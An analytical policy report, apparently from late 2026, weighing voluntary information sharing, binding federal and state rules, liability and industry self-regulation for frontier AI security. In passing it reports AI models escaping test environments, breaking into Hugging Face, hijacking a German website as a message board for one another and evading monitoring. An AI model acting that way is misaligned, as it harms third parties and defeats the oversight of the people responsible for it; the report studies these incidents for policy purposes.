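A and B each save money by withholding information, whether or not the other shares. Both therefore withhold and pay $19 million, although each would pay only $17 million if both shared. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn call this free-riding and conclude that society gains from information sharing only if suitable incentives accompany it.

In the same example, if legal protection removed the entire $1 million cost of sharing, two firms that both shared would pay $16 million each, but a firm that withheld while the other shared would still pay $14.5 million. Protection would make sharing cheaper, but firms would still have an incentive to free-ride, so the administration's preferred law could help and still not be enough.

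In this example, a subsidy of more than $2.5 million for each firm that shares would make sharing worthwhile whatever the other firm did. A cheaper method is to stop sending data to firms that contribute none. B would then pay $19 million if it withheld and $17 million if it shared, so it would share as long as it expected A to do the same. But the organisers would have to notice when a member handed over only trivial findings, which is difficult when nobody else knows what the member has found.

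Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, studied competing firms for which better security can help sell a product. They found that sharing security information and investing in security reinforce each other. Sharing was also more valuable for larger firms, and in industries where customers could easily switch between products. Frontier AI developers are large and sell close substitutes, so the result is encouraging for a voluntary scheme among them.

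The two papers differ on what happens to security budgets. In the earlier model, firms spend less once they share, and their security can improve or worsen depending on how useful the shared findings are and how far spending falls. An official who sets up an exchange therefore cannot assume that it will make members safer. Members may end up only as safe as before, but for less money, as A and B do.

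Firms in both models respond to their own costs and sales. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another company, and even if information sharing worked well, a developer that looked only at its own losses would spend too little on preventing such harm. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would make developers liable for it.

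### Defenders gain from early access

Many of the software flaws that strong models find are much older than the models. Cairncross says that AI has "dragged to the surface" decades-old problems. If defenders run these models first, they can repair the flaws before attackers learn of them, so the government should get strong models to defenders as quickly as possible.

In May, Kratsios described Anthropic's Mythos as a chance to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world". The June order, quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), promises that the "best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". Starks (2026) reports in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that by late September Cairncross thought the effort to spread models through critical infrastructure was "functioning well".

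The best example so far is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos directly to selected private companies and other defenders. The Internet Governance Project says these defenders found thousands of live flaws and patched systems without first sending the details through a government clearinghouse. It argues that network operators have every reason to protect their own systems and know best which patches will break something else. On this view, the June order is an obstacle because government review can delay the tools defenders need by up to 30 days, and the export-control directive that took Mythos offline in June was worse.

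Glasswing's release was restricted. Its partners had a head start because the public, and therefore most criminals, did not have the model. The project is evidence for giving defenders early access, but it offers little support for releasing a model to everyone quickly, which would shorten the head start. A mandatory review could preserve the head start if trusted defenders used the model in the meantime.

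The argument also assumes that defenders fix flaws about as fast as they find them. It would fail if new models revealed flaws that attackers regularly exploited before most organisations had installed the patches, or if the backlog of known, unfixed flaws kept growing after defenders got access to the models.

### Controls are hard to reverse

On 1 October, two days after six companies signed the White House accord, Cairncross explained why he would rather not move toward regulation. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reports him saying that once the government directly enters a field, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that "it is difficult to reverse that". He thought this would slow innovation at a time when the United States benefits from its speed.

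He reasons that officials who gain a power tend to extend it and seldom give it up, so a modest rule should be judged by what it may become as well as by its first version. David Sacks, the Trump adviser on AI, fears that a privately run scheme would expand in the same way. He has called proposals for voluntary standards and testing a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

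The history of securities regulation gives this fear some basis. As Frazier recounts, Congress in 1934 left stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1975 Congress expanded the commission's power to review and change the exchanges' rules, and to make its own. The exchanges still did much of the daily work, but federal officials increasingly decided the rules.

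Sacks adds that large companies can profit from such controls. He accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wants rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. If he is right, the companies that benefit would also have a reason to defend the rules against repeal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending.

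The government has already reversed some frontier AI rules, which counts against the claim that rules are hard to reverse. Trump repealed Biden's order, which technology groups had threatened to challenge, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. The government also lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models after informal negotiations, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But these were executive actions, which a president or an agency can undo without Congress. The securities example involved statutes and a permanent agency, which are much harder to remove.

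Frazier accepts, however, that some of the expansion in that example was justified, because experience had exposed gaps in what the exchanges did for themselves. Expanding a power for this reason may correct a mistake. Voluntary schemes can also grow, as Anthropic found in June.

A fair test of Cairncross's claim is whether lawmakers or regulators have relaxed statutory controls on a new technology once the danger had receded. Several clear cases would weaken the claim considerably, and much more than the repeal of one executive order does.

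### Delay would hand the lead to China

Trump made this argument most bluntly on 21 September, when he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised not to stifle something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He had postponed the June order for the same reason, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

The case for information sharing and fast innovation over binding rules depends on several claims: the United States is ahead in frontier AI, its security depends on staying ahead, binding rules would slow American companies without similarly delaying Chinese ones, and lost ground would be hard to recover. If all of these are true, even a useful rule may weaken American security overall.

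Cairncross has given the fullest account of why the US lead matters. He said at the Washington Post's AI event in October that the United States had never faced a world in which its adversaries "have the frontier". A month earlier, he had described the lead as "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). He said that progress is exponential, so a country that falls behind finds it much harder to catch up.

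Sacks is more concerned with how the delay would happen. He warned in August that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that issue driving licences, would "create long queues" of models waiting for approval, and that China would not adopt the same constraints. At Davos in January he had made a similar argument about public attitudes, calling pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). For Kratsios, winning the race means "adoption, adoption, adoption". He wants other countries to depend on American technology, so a rule that slowed sales abroad would matter to him even if American models remained the most capable.

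Kahn disputes the premise about China, pointing out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. These rules show that Beijing is willing to regulate AI, but a labelling rule would not necessarily delay a frontier model as a security review would.

A larger difficulty is that Cairncross himself says Chinese companies follow quickly by relying "quite a bit" on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July Kratsios claimed that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had distilled Anthropic's recently released Fable model. If copying is a large part of Chinese progress, each American release also gives competitors a model to copy. A rule that made American companies guard their weights and detect distillation could then lengthen their lead, even if it delayed them by a few weeks.

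How long a rule would delay a release therefore matters a great deal, as does what companies would have to do in the meantime. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer, though no law required it to. The argument that regulation would erode the American lead would be much weaker if developers could go through pauses like these, or a mandatory review of similar length, without visibly losing ground to China. It would also be weaker if China narrowed the gap while American companies faced no binding federal rules, because something other than regulation would then be eroding the lead.

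## The case for binding rules

Most people who want binding rules also support information sharing and government testing, but they object to letting companies choose whether to take part. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, wants companies to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

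Some AI companies support binding rules, at least in general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once publicly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, and Anthropic has been circulating its own draft safety bill in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation. He also wants independent monitors inside AI companies, and thinks only legislation can make every company accept them.

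### Harm to people outside the company

A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little to prevent harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face. If a criminal used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the patients might lose far more than the developer.

One firm's carelessness can also reduce other firms' incentive to take precautions. Kunreuther and Heal showed this in *Interdependent Security* (2003) using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen bags.

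The basic model has two identical firms. Protection costs each firm *c*. A direct attack on an unprotected firm succeeds with probability *p*, and an unprotected neighbour passes on harm with probability *q*. Either event causes a loss of *L*, and a firm can suffer that loss only once. Protection stops every direct attack but not harm from the neighbour.

If the neighbour protects itself, a firm either pays *c* for protection or expects to lose *pL* without it, so the firm protects itself if *c* < *pL*.

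If the neighbour is unprotected, a firm that buys protection still expects to lose *qL*, for a total cost of *c* + *qL*. Without protection it expects to lose *pL* from direct attacks, plus *qL* in the share of cases, 1 − *p*, where no direct attack has already caused the loss. Protection is the cheaper choice if

*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*

Subtracting *qL* from both sides leaves *c* < *pL* − *pqL*, or *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*). The firm is now willing to pay less, because the neighbour would sometimes have caused the loss anyway.

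Let *L* be 100, *p* 0.1, *q* 0.4 and *c* 8. A firm will pay up to 10 for protection if its neighbour is protected, but only up to 6 if its neighbour is not. At a price of 8, it will therefore buy protection only if its neighbour is protected. The table gives each firm's expected cost.

| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects itself | A: 8; B: 8 | A: 48; B: 10 |
| A does not | A: 10; B: 48 | A: 46; B: 46 |

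If both firms have protection, either one would raise its own cost from 8 to 10 by dropping it. If neither has protection, either one would raise its own cost from 46 to 48 by buying it alone. Both situations are therefore stable, so the two firms can remain unprotected at a cost of 46 each, even though buying protection together would reduce that to 8 each.

A modest fine of just over 2 on unprotected firms would lead each to buy protection whatever the other did, so neither would end up paying it. But at this price for protection, a voluntary scheme might also work. Each firm wants protection once it trusts the other to have it, so a believable promise could be enough. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could achieve the same result by making baggage checks a condition of membership.

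The model supports mandates much more strongly when protection costs more. At a price of 20, two protected firms would pay 20 each, far less than the 46 each would lose if neither were protected. But either could cut its cost to 10 by dropping its protection, so a promise alone would probably not last. At any price between 10 and 46, the firms face the same problem and need a penalty, a subsidy or some other outside pressure to reach the result that both prefer.

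More firms make the problem worse. In the version for computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the rest, a firm with *n* − 1 unprotected neighbours will pay at most *pL*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ for protection. With six firms and the same numbers, this limit is less than 0.8.

### How well the model fits AI developers

Frontier developers depend on each other's security. They may share suppliers and software, so a break-in at one can give attackers access to another. A thief who steals one company's weights can also use the stolen model to attack the others, even if they guard their own weights well.

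The value of *q* is harder to defend. In the example it is four times *p*, so an unprotected firm is more likely to harm its neighbour than to suffer a direct loss. Kunreuther and Heal rule this out for computer viruses, because a machine has to catch a virus before it can pass it on. Such a high *q* is more plausible for a model that breaks out of a test, since most of the damage may happen elsewhere. If *q* were 0.1, the range of prices at which both outcomes are stable would shrink from 6–10 to 9–10.

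Several other assumptions are too simple. Real security is a matter of degree, and none of it works perfectly. Thieves choose their targets, so one company's better security may send them to another company, harming it instead of helping it. Developers also differ greatly in size and exposure, although Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended the analysis to dissimilar firms in *You Only Die Once*. Nobody has good estimates of *p*, *q* or *L* for a frontier model.

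The biggest mismatch between the model and frontier AI strengthens the case for rules. In the model, everyone who can be hurt is also a firm choosing whether to buy protection. Hospital patients don't make that choice, and neither did Hugging Face when OpenAI decided how to contain its models. Even if all the developers coordinated perfectly, they could settle on a level of security that suited them but was too low for everyone else.

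### Competition and the price of keeping a promise

Security takes time as well as money. If one developer holds a model back for a month to improve its containment and a rival does not, customers may move to the rival, leaving the first company less revenue to spend on security and its next model. A rule that made both companies wait would remove most of this disadvantage, so an executive can sincerely ask Congress for a rule that their company does not follow voluntarily.

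Customers could in principle reward the careful company, as in Gal-Or and Ghose's model of competing firms. This works best for failures they notice, such as an outage or a leak of their data. They are less likely to notice how well a developer contained a model they never used. The competition argument is also weaker when a rule doesn't cover some serious competitors, which is why supporters of the voluntary system repeatedly cite China.

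The same pressure affects voluntary commitments. A promise to delay dangerous models requires nothing of a company until it has built one, and by then investors and customers may be waiting for its release. The White House task force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but the accord has no penalty for a company that misses it.

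A statute would also restrain officials. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. A company that expects the government to step in anyway may prefer a law that specifies when.

### What outsiders cannot check

In May, OpenAI's models hacked into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. The public learned of this from Reuters in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes the Reuters finding that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps".

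Lawmakers have no way to tell how typical that was. A Democratic and a Republican senator wrote in October that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*). The developers hold most of the records. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports ten incidents may be either more dangerous or more honest than one that reports none.

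A duty to report would make silence risky, but only for incidents that the law defines. California and New York generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, before an event counts as a critical safety incident, with an exception for a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 dropped the actual-harm requirement but also left out deception. A website takeover that hurt nobody could easily fall outside the state definitions, so the existing state laws might have missed one of the incidents that supporters of binding rules cite.

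### The laws already passed

California and New York passed their laws after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State legislators then put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The European Union had already adopted its AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models go further.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
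|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Largely the same group, after amendments that brought the law close to California's | Providers of models on the EU market; the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
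| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that hold it |
| Deadlines | 15 days to report a critical incident; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours to report an incident | Two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold; serious incidents "without undue delay" |
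| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; Commission enforcement began in August 2026 |

SB 53 covers some dangers that the June executive order does not. A large developer must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased model weights, and must report to the state on risks from models it uses only internally. The law also makes the published framework enforceable, because the state attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer does not follow it.

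That answers part of the worry about broken promises. But the company writes the framework and can legally rewrite it, even to lower its own standard, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The American penalties are small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual sales. That may be enough to make a company file a report, which costs little, but it would hardly persuade one to delay a major product. European fines grow with the company's turnover, so a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

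The EU Act also requires adequate security, whereas California mainly requires a developer to describe its security and follow that description. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It has held these powers for only four months, which is too short to show how readily it will use them. A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail about what the Act requires. Companies that sign it agree, for example, to make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

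It is less clear how the Act applies to models before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer whose unreleased model escaped could say that it was only doing research. The Commission could reply that the experiment became a real-world test once it ran on another company's servers, whatever the developer intended. Whether the Act covered a case like the Hugging Face break-in would depend on whether the experiment counted as real-world testing.

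### The proposals in Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier models were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer |
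| Who is covered | Frontier developers; the July version set heavier duties for larger ones | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Main duties | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards; the July version also required risk frameworks and incident reports | Outside evaluation and government approval | Meet government safety standards, publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
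| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Timing | The July version called for "timely" incident reports | Approval before release | Testing before internal or external use; most duties start after 18 months |
| Sanctions | The government may block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Civil penalties, blocked releases, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
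| Status | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with harm before release, because its evaluators would test a model before a company could use it internally. It would also let CAISSI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let the centre ban fully automated AI research. They call the 18-month wait the bill's biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

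MONITOR is a licensing law triggered by a model's release, so it offers less protection against a model that a developer never plans to sell. FRONTIER leaves companies the most freedom, because a developer could fulfill the law's disclosure and audit duties without having to meet any federal safety standard.

Anthropic's draft would set a higher bar for government action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

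Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models support this argument, because they did not have to meet any published threshold. For the same reason, a developer might see the draft as protection against arbitrary treatment. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies" and says it has advocated them since June. The draft shows that a company can support binding rules and still want to tightly limit the government's power to stop its products.

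None of this is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

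### Whether federal law should override the states

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, the state laws are the main binding rules written for frontier AI developers in the United States. A federal law could add to them or pre-empt them.

The first attempts to block state AI laws offered almost nothing in exchange. In 2025 Republicans in Congress sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance a condition of receiving broadband money. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration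 still needed Congress or a judge to override them.

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed imposing federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it took so much away from the states.

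Supporters of pre-emption argue that complying with fifty versions of each duty would use up staff time without making a model safer. New York, for example, allows 72 hours for an incident report, while California usually allows 15 days. Supporters also argue that the strictest state can end up setting policy for the country, because a model released in one state is available in the others. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national framework that goes beyond the president's voluntary review.

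The burden has so far been modest for frontier security. The rules mainly affect a few large companies, and New York has already brought its law closer to California's. A company can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The burden would grow if the states' laws diverged. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, which would demand much more than a published framework.

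Opponents care most about what the federal law would replace the state rules with. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium fails that test. A federal law with real security standards and a capable enforcer could pass that test even if it displaced SB 53.

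Congress has since tried several versions. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

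The three proposals in December would all leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls this "a floor – not a ceiling". It protects what the states have done, but it gives up relief from state rules, one of the main things Congress can offer companies in return for accepting federal ones. Obernolte, who co-led the July bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

### Whether regulators know enough

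Critics of mandates say that officials cannot keep up with a technology that its own developers struggle to understand. A regulator could mistakenly hold back a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and that approval might make everyone else less careful.

The voluntary system already depends on the NSA and CAISSI to judge models. If their officials cannot do this competently, making the review voluntary does not fix the problem. Their mistakes would matter more under a binding rule because companies could not ignore them, which is a reason to include deadlines and appeals.

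The expertise a regulator needs also depends on the rule. Checking whether a company reported a break-in within 72 hours requires investigators and access to records, but not an understanding of how the model works. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release, or how fast capabilities may grow, is far harder. The objection therefore has more force against MONITOR and the pacing powers in the SAFE AI Act than against SB 53.

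Congress could fund some of the missing expertise. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so spending even half the money on testing them would provide about $10 million a year for each. The institute warns that a testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, mandatory reviews would either be delayed or become a formality.

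FRONTIER and MONITOR would instead rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports this approach, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. Private verifiers may also be able to pay specialists more than the civil service does. But a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a laboratory could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. The institute thinks that, because there are so few companies to examine, government testers could be quicker and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

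## The case for liability and industry self-regulation

Liability and industry self-regulation are alternatives to both a purely voluntary system and a federal regulator. Under liability, courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued for liability and has also helped design an industry body.

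### Bessent's case for liability

Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). Six days later he told CNBC that the Hugging Face break-in was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers, not*, 2026).

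Liability is attractive because no official has to work out what good security looks like. A developer knows its own models best. If it has to pay for the damage they do, it can look for the cheapest way to prevent it, such as better containment or slower training.

Bessent also told the committee that the labs were asking for a liability exemption. The requests FedScoop describes only partly support his claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slowdown in AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds like relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and it would not stop a victim from suing. OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI is much closer to what Bessent described.

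### How damages change spending on security

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example on information sharing, that a developer spends *s* million dollars a year on security and expects to lose 100/(1 + *s*) million to breaches. Now suppose that the same breaches cost outsiders three times as much, and that courts make the developer pay a share *f* of the outsiders' losses. Its total expected cost, in millions, is

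*s* + (100 + 300*f*)/(1 + *s*)

This cost is lowest when (1 + *s*)² = 100 + 300*f*. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Share of outsiders' losses the developer pays | Spending on security | Expected losses to everyone | Spending plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 35.1 | 45.5 |
| 50% | 14.8 | 25.3 | 40.1 |
| All | 19 | 20 | 39 |

Total cost is lowest under full liability, but most of the possible reduction is achieved when a developer expects to pay for half the harm, because the first dollars spent on security reduce harm the most. Courts therefore don't have to catch every case. If developers pay for only a tenth of the harm, though, about two-thirds of the possible reduction is lost.

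The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. American accident law more often requires the victim to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful an AI developer has to be, or on who pays when an agent goes rogue. The customer who deployed the model may share the blame.

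### Where liability fails

Victims often cannot trace the harm to its source. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model, if any, wrote the attacker's code. Even when a model breaks in by itself, the developer may be the only one who knows. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

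Liability can make this worse by giving companies a reason to keep quiet. At its November meeting, the White House task force discussed ways for critical infrastructure firms to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. That would protect the likely victims of an attack, but AI developers have the same reason to keep quiet.

Damage can also exceed what a company owns. If an attack cost $50 billion and the developer had $5 billion, the developer could pay for only a tenth of the harm, as the second row of the table shows. Google could pay most conceivable claims, but a start-up with one powerful model could not.

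Nuclear power has a partial remedy for this. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The combined pool is more than $15 billion. This gives victims a reliable source of money, but the Act also limits the industry's liability to about that amount, so companies would not have to pay for damage beyond it.

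Contracts are another obstacle. A developer's terms of service can cap what a customer recovers or make the customer responsible for what the model does. These terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, but in many states those people cannot recover financial losses caused by negligence unless they also suffered an injury or property damage.

Litigation is also slow, and a frontier developer may release several models before a court rules on the first. Delay alone doesn't remove the incentive to invest in security, because the company still expects to pay damages eventually. But until then no one has a precedent to follow, and the executives who saved money on security may have left before the verdict.

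### The record of software liability

Software makers have faced little liability for decades. Their licences usually disclaim responsibility for defects, and courts generally enforce those terms. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue hackers, but since 2001 it has expressly barred suits under that law for negligent software design. President Biden proposed shifting more liability onto software makers in his 2023 cybersecurity strategy, but Congress did not pass a law to do so.

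In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta capped its liability in the "single-digit millions". Ten months after the crash, a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence. Unlike most victims of a cyberattack, Delta had good lawyers and could easily tell who had caused its losses.

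This record is strong evidence against relying on existing law, the approach that Bessent and the Trump adviser David Sacks favour, according to Eastland. It is weaker evidence against liability in general, because the United States has never made software companies pay for most of the harm caused by flaws in their products. A new European Union directive will make producers liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026, and producers will not be able to exclude this liability by contract. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

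Some members of Congress want stronger liability too. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by a model to sue its developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties pushing for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act also has liability terms. If existing law is as weak as the software cases suggest, Bessent's approach needs an act of Congress, as a licensing scheme does.

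### What insurers have made firms do

Insurance can make firms pay each year for the risk of a future lawsuit. An insurer that expects to pay for breaches has a reason to charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them.

After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers demanded that customers keep backups and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many firms had neglected these basic measures.

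Insurers have been much worse at checking. They often rely on a questionnaire, and may discover a false answer only after an attack. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the firm's policy, alleging that the firm had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The firm agreed to give up the policy. Insurers also compete for customers, so when premiums fall they have less power to insist on better security.

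Insurers tend to exclude risks that are too large or unfamiliar. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. Insurers can use years of claims to price ransomware coverage, but they have hardly any claims involving models that escape from tests. Without a law requiring developers to carry insurance, insurers will probably do little to improve frontier security.

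### How FINRA and INPO work

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body funded by its members, but federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. It writes rules, examines firms' records, fines offenders and can expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals, and can remove FINRA's officers. This supervision is also a legal safeguard. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because giving a private body the final say was probably unconstitutional. An AI body that could block a model's release would face the same problem.

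The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has fewer formal powers. The industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it presents them to the industry's chief executives as a group, so executives whose plants are poorly run are embarrassed in front of their peers. Operators must also belong to INPO to get coverage from the industry's mutual insurer, which charges more for plants with bad grades.

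INPO cannot close a plant, which has limited its influence. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better after the commission had shown that it would act.

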